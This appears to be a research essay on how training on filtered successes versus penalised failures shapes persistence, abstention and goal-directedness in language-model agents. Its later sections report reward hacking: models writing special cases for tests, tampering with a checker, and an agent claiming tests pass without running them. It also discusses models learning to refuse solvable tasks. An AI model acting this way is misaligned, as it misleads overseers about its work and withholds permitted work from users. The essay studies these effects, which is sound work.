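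The 3.8% figure is for imitation of clean solutions, so it is weak evidence about filtered self-training. Filtering couldn't have started from the untrained model, which had no successes to select. Even after the imitation stage, successes were so rare that progress would probably have been slow. Pyligent avoids this problem because every failed branch provides an example of when to turn back, whether or not the model later succeeds.

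The advantage was smaller in other tasks. On a mixed set of small Sudoku puzzles, Pyligent solved 82%, while a model trained only on correct solutions solved 65%. In Blocksworld, the figures were 50% and 29%. Returns helped with only about 11% of the nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks that only Pyligent solved, so most of the benefit there must have come from something else, perhaps the additional correct steps the model found while exploring.

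When Beresnev and colleagues trained models on failed Sudoku branches for three passes instead of one, the models chose better points to backtrack to but usually solved fewer puzzles. After backtracking, a model still has to find a better continuation, and extra training on failed branches doesn't teach it one.

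## Whether selecting successes teaches a model to keep trying

Selecting successes can teach a model to keep trying, because every failed attempt inside a successful trajectory was followed by another attempt. But a model that usually gives up produces few such trajectories. In the most direct experiment so far, the number of attempts stopped growing when the researchers removed the failure penalty. Neither filtering nor a penalty based on the group average teaches a model to stop on an impossible task, unless admitting failure earns some reward.

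### A worked example of giving up

Suppose an agent can attempt a task as often as it likes. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the agent recognizes a success and stops there. After a failed attempt, it stops with probability $s$ and otherwise tries again. Its chance of eventual success, $V$, is the chance that the first attempt works plus the chance that the agent fails, continues and succeeds later:

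$$V = q + (1-q)(1-s)\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-s)}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $s = 0.9$, the agent succeeds 32% of the time. The table shows the expected outcomes of 1,000 rollouts and how each outcome affects the choice between stopping and trying again.

| | Rollouts | Training on successes only | Failure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 300 | No effect | No effect |
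| Tries again and succeeds | 23 | Favors trying again | No effect |
| Stops after the first failure | 630 | No effect | Discourages stopping |
| Tries again, then stops without success | 47 | No effect | Discourages both |

One exact round of filtered self-training would remove early stopping. Stopping after a failure never leads to success, so the success-conditioned policy always tries again. If each attempt still worked 30% of the time, an agent with room for five attempts would succeed 83% of the time.

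A finite sample may contain too few retries to teach the model to keep trying. Only a fraction $(1-q)(1-s)$ of the successes, here 7%, contain a continued attempt. That is about two in every 100 rollouts, and there is a 10% chance that 100 rollouts contain none. A group of eight rollouts contains a successful retry only 17% of the time. GRPO penalizes at least one early stop in 96% of groups of eight, since it needs only one success and one failure in the group.

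The shortage mostly affects models that nearly always stop after a failure. If the agent stopped after 50% of its failures instead of 90%, about 16 rollouts in 100 would contain a successful retry.

The calculation also assumes that the model treats all points after a failure alike, so that a retry on one task teaches it to retry on every other. But a language model's output depends on the whole failed attempt, and no two attempts are identical. If it responds differently to a second failure than to a first, examples of successful retries after a second failure are much rarer, because only about 1.6 rollouts in 1,000 succeed after two or more failures. How far a few examples generalize has to be measured, because the exact rule doesn't determine it.

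Penalizing failures helps less here than one might expect from the table. The agent already stops after most failures, so each penalized stop changes its behavior only slightly. If all points after a failure share adjustable scores, using the average reward as the baseline reduces the variance of the update to the choice between stopping and trying again by only about a third. A large difference between the two methods would have to build up over many updates.

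### Removing the failure penalty

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw such a difference build up in *e3*, where they compared GRPO with a variant called GRPOMask. GRPOMask gives failed answers zero weight, so it resembles filtered self-training with fresh samples.

The researchers trained models on Countdown and on a set of math problems. For Countdown, they trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B for 90 training steps on puzzles with five numbers, with about 2,000 tokens per answer. A single answer can contain many attempts, and the model has to check each one itself. In one example from the paper, the model reached the target of 466 at its 24th numbered step, after adding up all five numbers seven times and getting 233 each time. A filter would keep the whole answer, including the failed attempts, so one long success can supply many examples of trying again.

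| | GRPO | GRPOMask |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and length, Countdown | Increased | Leveled off |
| Attempts, mathematics | More than with masking | Decreased |
| Entropy over the next token | Higher | Collapsed |
| Distinct attempts in failed Countdown answers | More | Fewer |
| Answers beyond the training length, mathematics | Less repetition | More endings in repeated text |

Accuracy on Countdown was also lower with masking. On the hardest mathematics problems, which a much stronger model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, GRPO's lead grew when the models could write twice as much.

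Setlur and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty on failed answers, which lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including the marker that ends it. The lost probability goes to other continuations, such as "Wait" followed by a check and a new attempt. If the longer answer succeeds, the reward makes that whole sequence more likely, and later failures push the model to continue even further. Training on successes cannot directly make the model less likely to end a wrong answer, because every ending in its data follows a correct one.

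This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the penalty also lowers the probability of "Wait" in long answers that fail. With fresh samples, dropping the penalty leaves the average direction of the first update on a task unchanged, so GRPO can't favor longer answers on average unless trying again helps. With the penalty, the model seems to learn the same lesson more reliably and to keep the variety that success-only training tends to lose. That variety matters because an agent with only one idea left gains little from another attempt.

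As training went on, GRPO also made each new attempt on Countdown depend more on the earlier ones, and the model became much less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made. This behavior is closer to persistence than what pass@k measures.

### Checking has to be easier than solving

Trying again is useful only if the model can recognize a failure. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $q$ and only the last answer counts. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it stops with the same probability after either, so its last answer is right with probability $q$ however many attempts came before it. Successful and failed trajectories then contain the same number of attempts on average, so neither filtering nor policy gradient changes how often the model tries again, though both can still improve $q$.

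Setlur and colleagues use the term "verification-generation gap" for the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them. The gap is large in Countdown, because evaluating an equation is much easier than finding one. It is small when multiplying two five-digit numbers, because checking the product takes about as much work as calculating it.

They tested the role of the gap by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on multiplication, with and without first fine-tuning it on examples that check intermediate steps. Without the fine-tuning, the number of checks was about the same whether or not GRPO penalized failures, and letting the model write 16 times as much improved accuracy by at most 2%. With the fine-tuning, GRPO increased the number of checks, and the model made good use of extra length. When failures were masked rather than penalized, the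 number of checks stayed low even in the fine-tuned model.

The fine-tuning used stronger models' solutions, so it could have taught multiplication as well as checking. But the penalty increased checking only in the model that had already learned to check. A coding agent with a good test suite has an even larger gap between solving and checking than a model solving Countdown, because the tests check its work. It is unclear whether the failure penalty matters as much for such an agent, since these experiments gave the model no outside feedback.

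### A simplified model of stopping

Setlur and colleagues also built a small model in which checking is perfect. At each step, a policy picks one of 100 actions or stops. One action is correct and ends the trajectory with a reward of 1. The reward is 0 if the policy stops first or takes more than 100 steps. Each choice depends only on the previous action, and the policy has a separate set of adjustable scores for each possible previous action.

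Under GRPO, the average length rose from 15 steps to 45 as stopping became less likely. Once the policy had found the correct action often enough, it learned to choose that action quickly, and the length fell again. Under masking, neither the reward nor the length increased.

This is consistent with the calculation above, in which one round of training on successes eliminates stopping. An exact round would eliminate it here too, because no successful trajectory contains an early stop. But successes are very rare in the simplified model. The policy's starting scores make the correct action so unlikely that fewer than one trajectory in 1,000 reaches it, and each update uses a single trajectory, so nearly every masked update is zero. The simplified model also drops the assumption that all points after a failure are alike. A success changes only the scores for the actions that came up in it,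 so what the policy learns doesn't carry over to points after other actions.

The penalty in this model's GRPO run probably works more like a fixed one, because the accompanying proof gives each wrong action an advantage of −1. If the baseline were the average of a small group, the penalty would almost always be zero, because successes are so rare that almost every group would contain only failures.

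Even a fixed penalty shouldn't make stopping less likely on average when success is almost impossible. The likely reason it did is that the update divides by the length of the trajectory. Suppose a policy stops with probability $\sigma$ at each step and never succeeds. For a trajectory of $L$ steps, including the final stop, the direction that makes stopping more likely has size $1 - \sigma L$. This averages to zero, because the average length is $1/\sigma$. After dividing by $L$, the average becomes

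$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\right] - \sigma > 0,$$

since short trajectories now count for more. A penalty on every trajectory therefore pushes stopping down even if no action is ever correct. For an average length of 15, $\mathbb{E}[1/L]$ is 0.19 and $\sigma$ only 0.07, so the effect is large. The rise from 15 to 45 is thus weak evidence that policies persist because persistence pays. The language-model experiments don't have this problem, since their version of GRPO didn't divide each answer's update by its length.

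### Longer answers without more persistence

Other experiments confirm that length is a poor measure of persistence. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also trained Countdown models with only the positive or only the negative part of the update. It traced the initial growth in length entirely to the negative part, as *e3* would predict. But dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation produced the longest answers, and training reward stalled.

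*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the growth in length to the way PPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens. Samineni and colleagues blamed the same kind of division by length for longer wrong answers under GRPO. When most rewards are negative, this averaging would lengthen answers even if the added text were useless.

In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first try. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added little reward. A model that keeps writing after it has solved a problem isn't recovering from a failure, so this growth can't be persistence in the sense used here.

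The count of distinct attempts in *e3* is better evidence, but even in that paper, reinforcement learning doesn't always have an advantage. When Setlur and colleagues let ten open models generate more tokens on AIME 2025, those trained with reinforcement learning improved only slightly more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had only imitated DeepSeek's R1. Nearly all the models gained little beyond 16,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that R1's solutions varied enough in length to teach the smaller model to keep searching. If so, supervised training can teach persistence when its data contain enough examples of it, and a shortage of such examples limits filtered self-training more than its loss function does.

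### When training favors stopping early

A short length limit can make it better for a model to commit to a guess than to keep searching. Suppose its guess is right 30% of the time. Further search would find the right answer 80% of the time, but only a quarter of these searches would finish within the limit. Searching would then succeed only 20% of the time, so training on outcomes favors committing to the guess. Filtering discards the unfinished searches, while GRPO penalizes them if another answer in the group succeeds.

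Setlur and colleagues saw this when they trained on easy mathematics problems. The model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens did best when tested at that limit, but it gained nothing when they raised the test limit from 8,000 to 32,000. It had learned to stop early, often with a wrong answer. Training with a limit of 16,000 tokens made the updates noisier, and that model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

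The right token limit also depends on how hard the problems are. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, training on problems of all difficulties gave 58.9% accuracy on a similar mix, while training on easy problems alone gave 54.3%. But when the models could write 32,000 tokens on AIME 2025, the model trained only on easy problems did better. The hard training problems often needed more than 8,000 tokens, so training on them discouraged long searches.

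Setlur and colleagues therefore trained first on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. This raised the AIME 2025 score of Qwen3-1.7B from 35.5% to 43.8%. The limit can also be too generous for easy problems. A Countdown model trained on three-number puzzles with a generous token limit learned to make many short attempts, and on six-number puzzles it kept abandoning attempts before it had used all the numbers. The study of multi-turn reinforcement learning found that an agent's limit on turns has a similar effect.

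*DLER* (2025) describes how a tight length limit can make training favor short answers too much. On many prompts, all 16 answers scored zero, mainly because they were too long. Easy prompts with short answers then dominated the training signal, and the answers in one run settled at around 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Leaving out prompts on which every answer got the same score let the model lengthen its answers again. A simple filter for successes would make the problem worse, because it keeps all the short successes on easy prompts and nothing from prompts on which every answer failed.

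A developer who keeps only the shortest success for each task, as Corrêa and colleagues did with plans, also removes most retries. In the worked example, 7% of all successes contain a retry. If the developer samples eight rollouts per task and keeps only the success with the fewest attempts, that success contains a retry only when none of the eight succeeded on its first attempt. This lowers the share of kept successes with a retry to 1.4%.

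### Impossible tasks

An agent that always tries again will waste a lot of work on tasks it can't complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognize such tasks by removing tools that agents had needed to solve 1,036 tasks. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was still possible and to stop if it wasn't. The models wrongly continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the altered tasks. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest success rate on the original tasks, wrongly continued on 54.6%. The study doesn't compare training methods, and it tests judgment before the first attempt rather than after repeated failures.

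Ordinary filtered self-training can't teach an agent to stop on impossible tasks, because the training data contain only tasks on which continuing eventually worked. *QUEST* (2026), a recipe for training research agents, keeps only solved tasks for its supervised stage. Its developers reserved 864 tasks that no rollout had solved for reinforcement learning. Reserving them makes sense if they are merely hard, but a filter can't distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones.

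GRPO doesn't learn from these tasks either until some attempt succeeds. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the example of eight failed attempts at a programming problem. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, a fifth ran out after one failed call, and three used all eight turns and settled on a faulty program. The mistakes differ, and most involve continuing unproductively, but GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. The paper's method still uses these attempts by showing a teacher model what went wrong and training the agent to match the teacher.

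Groups with only failures can be very common. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics with four answers per question. In one logged run, 55% of the groups contained only failures and 14.5% only successes. They compared a group-average baseline with fixed rewards of +1 and −1:

| Answers per question | Group average | Fixed rewards |
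|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Fixed rewards helped mostly when groups were small, and sampling more answers was an effective alternative. This conflicts with the finding by Xiong and colleagues that problems with only wrong answers did the most harm under a fixed penalty. One possible reason is that the untrained model scored 25.5%, which is very low for a model of this kind on easy problems. Many of its failures may therefore have been errors of format or length, which a penalty can correct quickly.

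Nie and colleagues prove that in groups of $G$ answers that all fail, the average effect of a fixed penalty is proportional to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, where $p$ is the success rate. The penalty helps if success is rare but possible. On an impossible task the average effect is zero, unless the update divides by length, so a fixed penalty doesn't teach a model to stop there either.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

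To teach a model to stop, a developer has to score an honest admission of failure above a wrong answer. The simplest way is to let the admission pass the filter as a success, as Xue and colleagues do for the impossible tasks in EvoCUA. They found that their agents quickly learned to recognize failure, but that learning when a task was complete required a careful balance of examples. The agents stopped too early when the data had too many successful endings and didn't stop at all when it had too few.

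The filter should accept a model's admission that it can't do a task only when the task really is impossible. If the filter accepts every refusal, refusing always passes while answering sometimes fails, so the model can learn to refuse even tasks it usually solves. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that is correct with a fixed probability $p = 0.6$. Exact filtering raises its refusal rate to 16% after one round, 59% after five and 95% after ten.

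*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse Countdown puzzles. The filter kept both correct answers and refusals. One reinforcement learning run gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and another gave refusals 0 instead of −1. The paper's own method, CaRL, uses the second set of rewards and adds refusals made by rewriting the model's failed answers. The table gives the results in percent, including a test on Sudoku, which none of the models trained on.

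| Training | Countdown, correct | Countdown, refused | Share of failures without a refusal | Sudoku, correct | Sudoku, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 13.9 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| Refusals score −1 | 64.1 | 0.3 | 99.0 | 43.3 | 13.1 |
| Refusals score 0 | 62.7 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 44.6 | 12.1 |
| Filter keeps refusals | 59.1 | 35.2 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| CaRL | 61.0 | 37.2 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 36.6 |

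Ordinary reinforcement learning nearly eliminated refusals. When a group contains a correct answer, GRPO penalizes the refusals in it, and when every answer fails, nothing encourages refusing. Raising the score for refusing didn't help this model, probably because it refused too rarely for the score to matter much. It did help the 14-billion-parameter version, reducing the share of its failures without a refusal from 79% to 23%. CaRL makes up for the lack of refusals by placing one next to each wrong answer, so even a group in which every answer failed has different scores to compare.

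Training on the filtered data taught the model to refuse on Countdown but led it to refuse almost every Sudoku. This fits the concern about a filter that accepts all refusals. But unlike the models in the reinforcement learning runs, the filtered model trained on a fixed dataset, and its learning rate was 80 times as high. Either difference could have made it generalize worse.

The puzzles were also solvable, though hard for the model. In one example, the model refused after getting no closer than 89 to a target of 151, although a solution existed. *e3* trained models to keep searching on the same kind of puzzle. Whether another attempt is useful or wasted depends on the model's chance of finding the solution with its remaining tokens.

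Rewards determine how large that chance must be. *TIAR* (2026) points out that if a correct answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, abstaining is worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 50%. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt should therefore abstain if it can make only one attempt and has to submit the result. With two independent attempts and a reliable check, its chance of succeeding at least once is 51%, so it should try. If it can also abstain after both attempts fail, trying can't lower its score. These scores therefore discourage wrong answers but don't teach an agent to stop early unless attempts are also penalized.

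A reward for abstaining can also make a model abstain on most problems. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for saying "I don't know" on grade-school mathematics problems, of which it initially answered 70% correctly. Their theory predicts that GRPO favors answering when the success rate times the reward for a correct answer exceeds the reward for abstaining. No run above this threshold collapsed into abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have abstained on many it could have solved. A filter that accepts every refusal rewards refusing as much as a correct answer, so any model that sometimes fails falls below the threshold.

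*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards abstention only on questions that lack necessary information, where abstaining scores 1 and answering scores 0. On complete questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining −1. This requires someone to label which questions can be answered. With those labels, a filter could also keep only the justified abstentions. But it would discard both wrong answers and needless abstentions, without penalizing the abstentions more.

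## Whether this kind of selection makes a model goal-directed

Filtered self-training can make a model goal-directed without a failure penalty, but this probably depends on how varied the mistakes in its training are. The argument has four premises:

1. A model that trains on its own trajectories meets its own mistakes.
2. Selecting by outcome favors trajectories that repair those mistakes.
3. Across many tasks, one general disposition to reach the outcome fits the kept trajectories better than many separate habits do.
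4. Such a disposition is goal-directedness.

None of the premises requires a failure penalty, though a penalty can make the second and third easier to satisfy.

The first premise is almost guaranteed to be true, since a kept run includes whatever the model did wrong along the way. But the filter keeps a biased sample of mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts to fix a bug, 400 contained a bad edit and only 80 of those passed the filter, so the model trains on mistakes that it repaired or that turned out not to matter. Developers weaken the premise further when they cut wasted steps out of successful runs, keep only the shortest success, or train for a long time on mistakes that an older version of the model made.

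The second premise follows from the rule for the success-conditioned policy, which raised the chance of a repair in that example from 20% to 80% in one round. A penalty would let the model learn from more of its attempts, but with or without one, the premise fails if the model has an easier way to succeed, such as getting the answer right the first time and never changing it.

### One disposition or many habits

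A coding agent might learn to restore a file when an import breaks, rerun a command when the network times out, and check leap years when a date is off by one. These are separate habits, each with its own trigger and response. Another agent might compare the state of the program with what the task requires and keep trying new fixes as long as the two differ. Both agents could behave identically on the mistakes that came up in training.

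In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give the most explicit argument for expecting the second kind of agent. They describe a trained AI as a combination of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions, and predict that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes gets it selected in training. A kludge, their term for a collection of narrow motivations that together earn a high reward, does badly in a new training environment for which it has no tailored motivation. If the model still knows what would work there, training strengthens whichever broader pattern made it act on that knowledge. They compare this to the way language models learn general rules instead of memorizing text, because many examples strengthen a general rule while only a few strengthen a narrow one.

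Mallen and Shlegeris write about reinforcement learning and don't discuss filtered self-training. But their model covers any process that selects patterns by the behavior they cause, including a filter on outcomes, and their argument doesn't depend on penalizing failures.

Selection favors the general disposition more strongly when training produces unfamiliar mistakes more often. Suppose every attempt contains one mistake, and the model is initially equally likely to respond to it with the general disposition or with a set of habits. The general disposition leads to success 60% of the time. The habits also succeed 60% of the time on familiar mistakes, but only 20% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Each exact round of filtering multiplies the odds of the general disposition by its success rate divided by the habits' overall success rate.

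| Share of mistakes that are unfamiliar | Success with the general disposition | Success with habits | Rounds until the general disposition is nine times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | Never |
| 10% | 60% | 56% | 32 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 6 |
| 100% | 60% | 20% | 2 |

Developers usually run only a few rounds, often on the same tasks, so mistakes that were unfamiliar in the first round may be familiar by the third. If so, selection alone would favor the general disposition only slightly.

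Even within a single round, a greater variety of mistakes favors a general disposition over separate habits, because the network has to learn each habit from examples. The 1,000 attempts above included 64 successful repairs. If the mistakes fall evenly into four kinds, the network has 16 examples of each habit. With 100 kinds, it has 0.64 examples of each habit on average and none for about half the kinds, but it can still learn a general disposition from all 64.

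Penalizing failures would add information here. With the average reward as the baseline, all 400 attempts with a bad edit affect the update, and only about 2% of the 100 kinds of mistake would be missing from those attempts. Penalizing one failure doesn't show the model how to repair that particular mistake, but penalizing many could make it less likely to ignore mistakes in general. The experiments on tail narrowing found that filtering also tends to lose hard problems over repeated rounds. The remaining repairs may then be a small set of easy ones that the model could learn as habits.

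Mallen and Shlegeris themselves think it quite plausible that training has too little variety to rule out a kludge. If a developer uses only a handful of kinds of reward, the model might learn a separate motivation for each. They also list considerations unrelated to success rates. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones, which favors it, but a habit is faster because it doesn't require reasoning about consequences. Current models also still behave much like their pretrained versions, even after reinforcement learning. This last point probably applies more strongly to filtered self-training, where the target is a reweighting of what the starting model already did.

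Experiments on a different behavior, reward hacking, suggest that the effect of training depends a lot on the starting model. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on some exploits with a supervised loss, and tested them on the others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits they had not trained on. Qwen 3 models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack, so they had mostly gained the skill rather than the propensity.

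In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, supervised training also had effects well beyond its data. The dataset contained 1,073 short dialogues, covering 35 low-stakes tasks, in which an assistant gives poor answers that score well on a metric the user has named. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, so the training was imitation, not self-training. Still, both experiments are evidence against the idea that a supervised loss can teach only behavior specific to the training tasks.

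### Behavior on unfamiliar mistakes

To test the third premise, a developer could exclude some kinds of mistake from the training data and then have the trained model continue from just after one of them. The model should be able to repair the mistake when someone points it out, so that a failure to repair it unprompted would reflect the model's disposition rather than a lack of skill. The developer should also run the test on the starting model, since it may already be fairly good at recovering. The table lists the expected result for each kind of agent.

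| Situation | Local habits | General disposition |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of mistake absent from training | Repairs it about as often as before training | Repairs it more often |
| A mistake that causes no error message | Usually continues | Often finds it by checking the result against the task |
| A familiar mistake whose usual repair is blocked | Repeats the repair or stops | Looks for another way |
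| A failing test that the instructions call obsolete | Repairs it anyway | Leaves it alone |

The situation with the obsolete test is important because a broad habit, such as trying something new after every error message, could produce the right behavior in several of the other situations. Only an agent whose actions depend on the requested outcome would stop repairing the test once it no longer mattered.

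*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to the original article, makes a similar prediction about more capable systems. A model that coherently sought reward would pursue it in creative new ways as they became available, while a model whose reward hacking came from a kludge tuned to its training would probably not carry out very unfamiliar strategies competently.

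The evidence doesn't settle whether filtered self-training produces goal-directed or habitual agents. The agents in the study of multi-turn reinforcement learning acted better after inserted errors, but those errors came in the same two tasks they had trained on. Nobody seems to have trained on filtered successes while holding out whole kinds of mistake. The answer may also lie in between, since Mallen and Shlegeris treat the difference as one of degree. A useful experiment would therefore measure how quickly the improvement in recovery shrinks as mistakes become less like those in training.

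### Which outcome the model pursues

The fourth premise is true by definition if goal-directedness means a disposition to bring about an outcome across varied circumstances, changing the means when one fails. It is less obvious under other definitions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By their account, a classifier trained with an ordinary log-likelihood loss has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. They don't apply this to filtered self-training, but a filter weights outcomes even more unequally, giving successes a weight of one and failures a weight of zero. The loss would look neutral to someone who saw only the filtered data.

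*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers who take the behavioral approach attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does, while those who take the mechanistic approach look for states inside the model that correspond to goals. If the paper is right, accepting the fourth premise is partly a choice about how to describe the model. The tests on unfamiliar mistakes would still be useful, because they predict what an agent will do whether or not we call it goal-directed.

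It is also unclear which outcome the model would pursue. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the only red object in a training environment is the goal, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal or the reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans do not mainly pursue it. A model trained on runs that passed tests could come to pursue correct programs, passing tests or satisfied users.

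Turner thinks reinforcement learning can produce goals, though his argument is sometimes taken to deny this. He expects an agent rewarded for putting trash away to steer toward futures in which the trash has been put away, but he doubts that it will mainly care about the reward itself. His essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. It doesn't discuss filtered self-training, although he says that a loss also reshapes how a model thinks. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the metric that shaped an agent from the state of the world the agent tries to reach. The two can differ, and only the second still guides the agent after training ends.

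The behavior a model learns from filtered self-training can differ greatly from the outcome the filter selects for. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt urged it to pass every test, even by writing special cases, and it hacked the tests this way 28% of the time. The researchers removed all such solutions, then fine-tuned the model on the honest ones without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before training. When the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training, fine-tuning on honest solutions made hacking less common.

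This probably happened because the honest solutions still contained reasoning that the system prompt had encouraged. In half of them the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. Training on these solutions without the prompt taught the model to reason this way even when the prompt was absent. Part of the effect may have come from subtler features of the model's own text, since the effect was weaker when other models trained on the same solutions. In a comment on the result, Turner says it supports his view that training reinforces the reasoning behind an action as well as the action.

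This matters for any method that removes a hint before training, including STaR's rationalization and the recovery trajectories for computer-use agents. The filter guarantees that the attempt ended well, but the model also learns whatever reasoning the hint produced. An imperfect filter can also let through attempts that cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, where models can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks it, they learned to hack when as little as 1% of their supervised data contained hacks.

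The four premises don't imply that the model will care about anything beyond the current task. The filter checks the outcome of one attempt, so it doesn't directly favor a model that plans for what happens afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris also stress that a motivation, in their sense, can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket to have a closing one.

### Reweighting, imitation and prediction

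Selection mostly reweights what the starting model already does, since an exact round can't create an action that had no chance of occurring. This doesn't rule out making a model goal-directed, because reweighting can turn a rare way of working into the normal one. In the earlier example, reverting a bad edit went from 1% of cases to 71% in five exact rounds. Policy-gradient training also learns only from attempts that the model samples, so anyone who thinks this limit prevents selection from making a model goal-directed should think the same of reinforcement learning.

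A model can also learn persistence by imitating persistent people, so persistence alone is weak evidence of outcome-based training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that models trained on human text imitate agents with goals, including goals that nobody mentioned in the prompt. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a model must be capable of long-term planning to predict people who plan.

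Imitation and selection do differ in what determines how much a model persists and in what way. A model that imitates people gives up where people would, whereas selection favors whatever works for the model. One could tell the two apart with some tasks where repeating a failed command works and others where the agent has to switch to a different command. Selection should teach the model to respond differently in the two cases, but imitating people who never encountered this difference should not.

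A third objection is that a supervised loss teaches a model what successful text looks like, which need not make it seek success. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that such training leaves the model a predictor, which now predicts only the kind of text that would earn a high reward. The alternative is that it becomes an agent that optimizes for reward. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail:

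- The model already has machinery for predicting how agents choose their actions, and training could repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own actions.
- Describing exactly what kind of text earns a high reward could be more complicated than having a simple goal and working out what is rewarded.

Hubinger and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as mostly safe when its data resemble the pretraining data, except when the data are a model's own outputs, especially outputs selected for something other than being representative of the world. They expect fine-tuning on trajectories chosen for high reward to be "essentially the same" as the corresponding reinforcement learning update.

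The mathematics gives some support to the prediction view, at least for a single round, because the success-conditioned policy is the starting model's distribution conditioned on success. Suppose two repairs are equally common, and one works 90% of the time while the other works 45% of the time. After one exact round, the model chooses the better repair only two thirds of the time, whereas a model that reliably sought success would always choose it. After ten rounds, if their success rates stay the same, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the better repair. Repetition therefore makes a conditioned predictor act increasingly like an agent that picks the best option.

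The objection to filtered self-training would apply equally to REINFORCE, because the first update on fresh samples has the same direction under both. An agent that uses tools also can't succeed just by writing text that looks successful. When a coding agent runs its tests, the result depends on the program, and if the tests fail, the agent has to fix it. An agent that had learned only to look successful might report that all tests pass without running them. A filter that checks the program itself would discard that run if the program were wrong but keep it if the program happened to be right.

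### A reward that nobody wrote down

This selection can also be unintentional. Corrêa and colleagues argue that when people publish some of a model's outputs and the next model trains on text from the web, the choice of what to publish acts as a reward. They note that GPT-3.5 was trained on web text collected after GPT-3's release, which included GPT-3 outputs that people had chosen to share.

Suppose people publish an output $y$ with probability $c(y)$. The published outputs then follow

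$$p(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,c(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,c(y')},$$

which has the same form as the success-conditioned policy, with the chance of publication in place of the reward. The first training step on them therefore makes the model more likely to produce text that people publish. The table gives a made-up example.

| Type of answer | Share before | Chance of publication | Share after one exact round |
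|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 30% | 81% |
| Wrong but convincing | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy improves, but because hardly anyone publishes answers that admit ignorance, the model almost stops giving them, which nobody intended. If safety training had taught the model to admit ignorance, this selection would work against that training. Corrêa and colleagues worry about this kind of conflict, and about biases in people's choices that could build up over generations. $c(y)$ is harder for a developer to inspect than an explicit reward function, because it depends on the habits of many people and on how the developer collects web pages.

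The argument is sound about the direction of the pressure but gives little indication of its size. Most web text comes from people, which dilutes the effect, and developers' later training could reverse it. The proof of equivalence to REINFORCE also requires weighting outputs from older models by how likely the current model is to produce them, which a developer who scrapes the web can't easily do. The planning experiments used a program to check the plans and involved no users or safety training, so they show that repeated selection can improve a skill but don't test whether it undermines safety.

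Published text is also a poor source of recoveries, because people who fix a program with a model's help usually share the finished program without the failed edits. This kind of selection favors outputs that people like but mostly fails to meet the first premise, since the next model isn't trained on the mistakes. But Corrêa and colleagues expect future training data to include agents' logs, and those could contain both the mistakes and the repairs.

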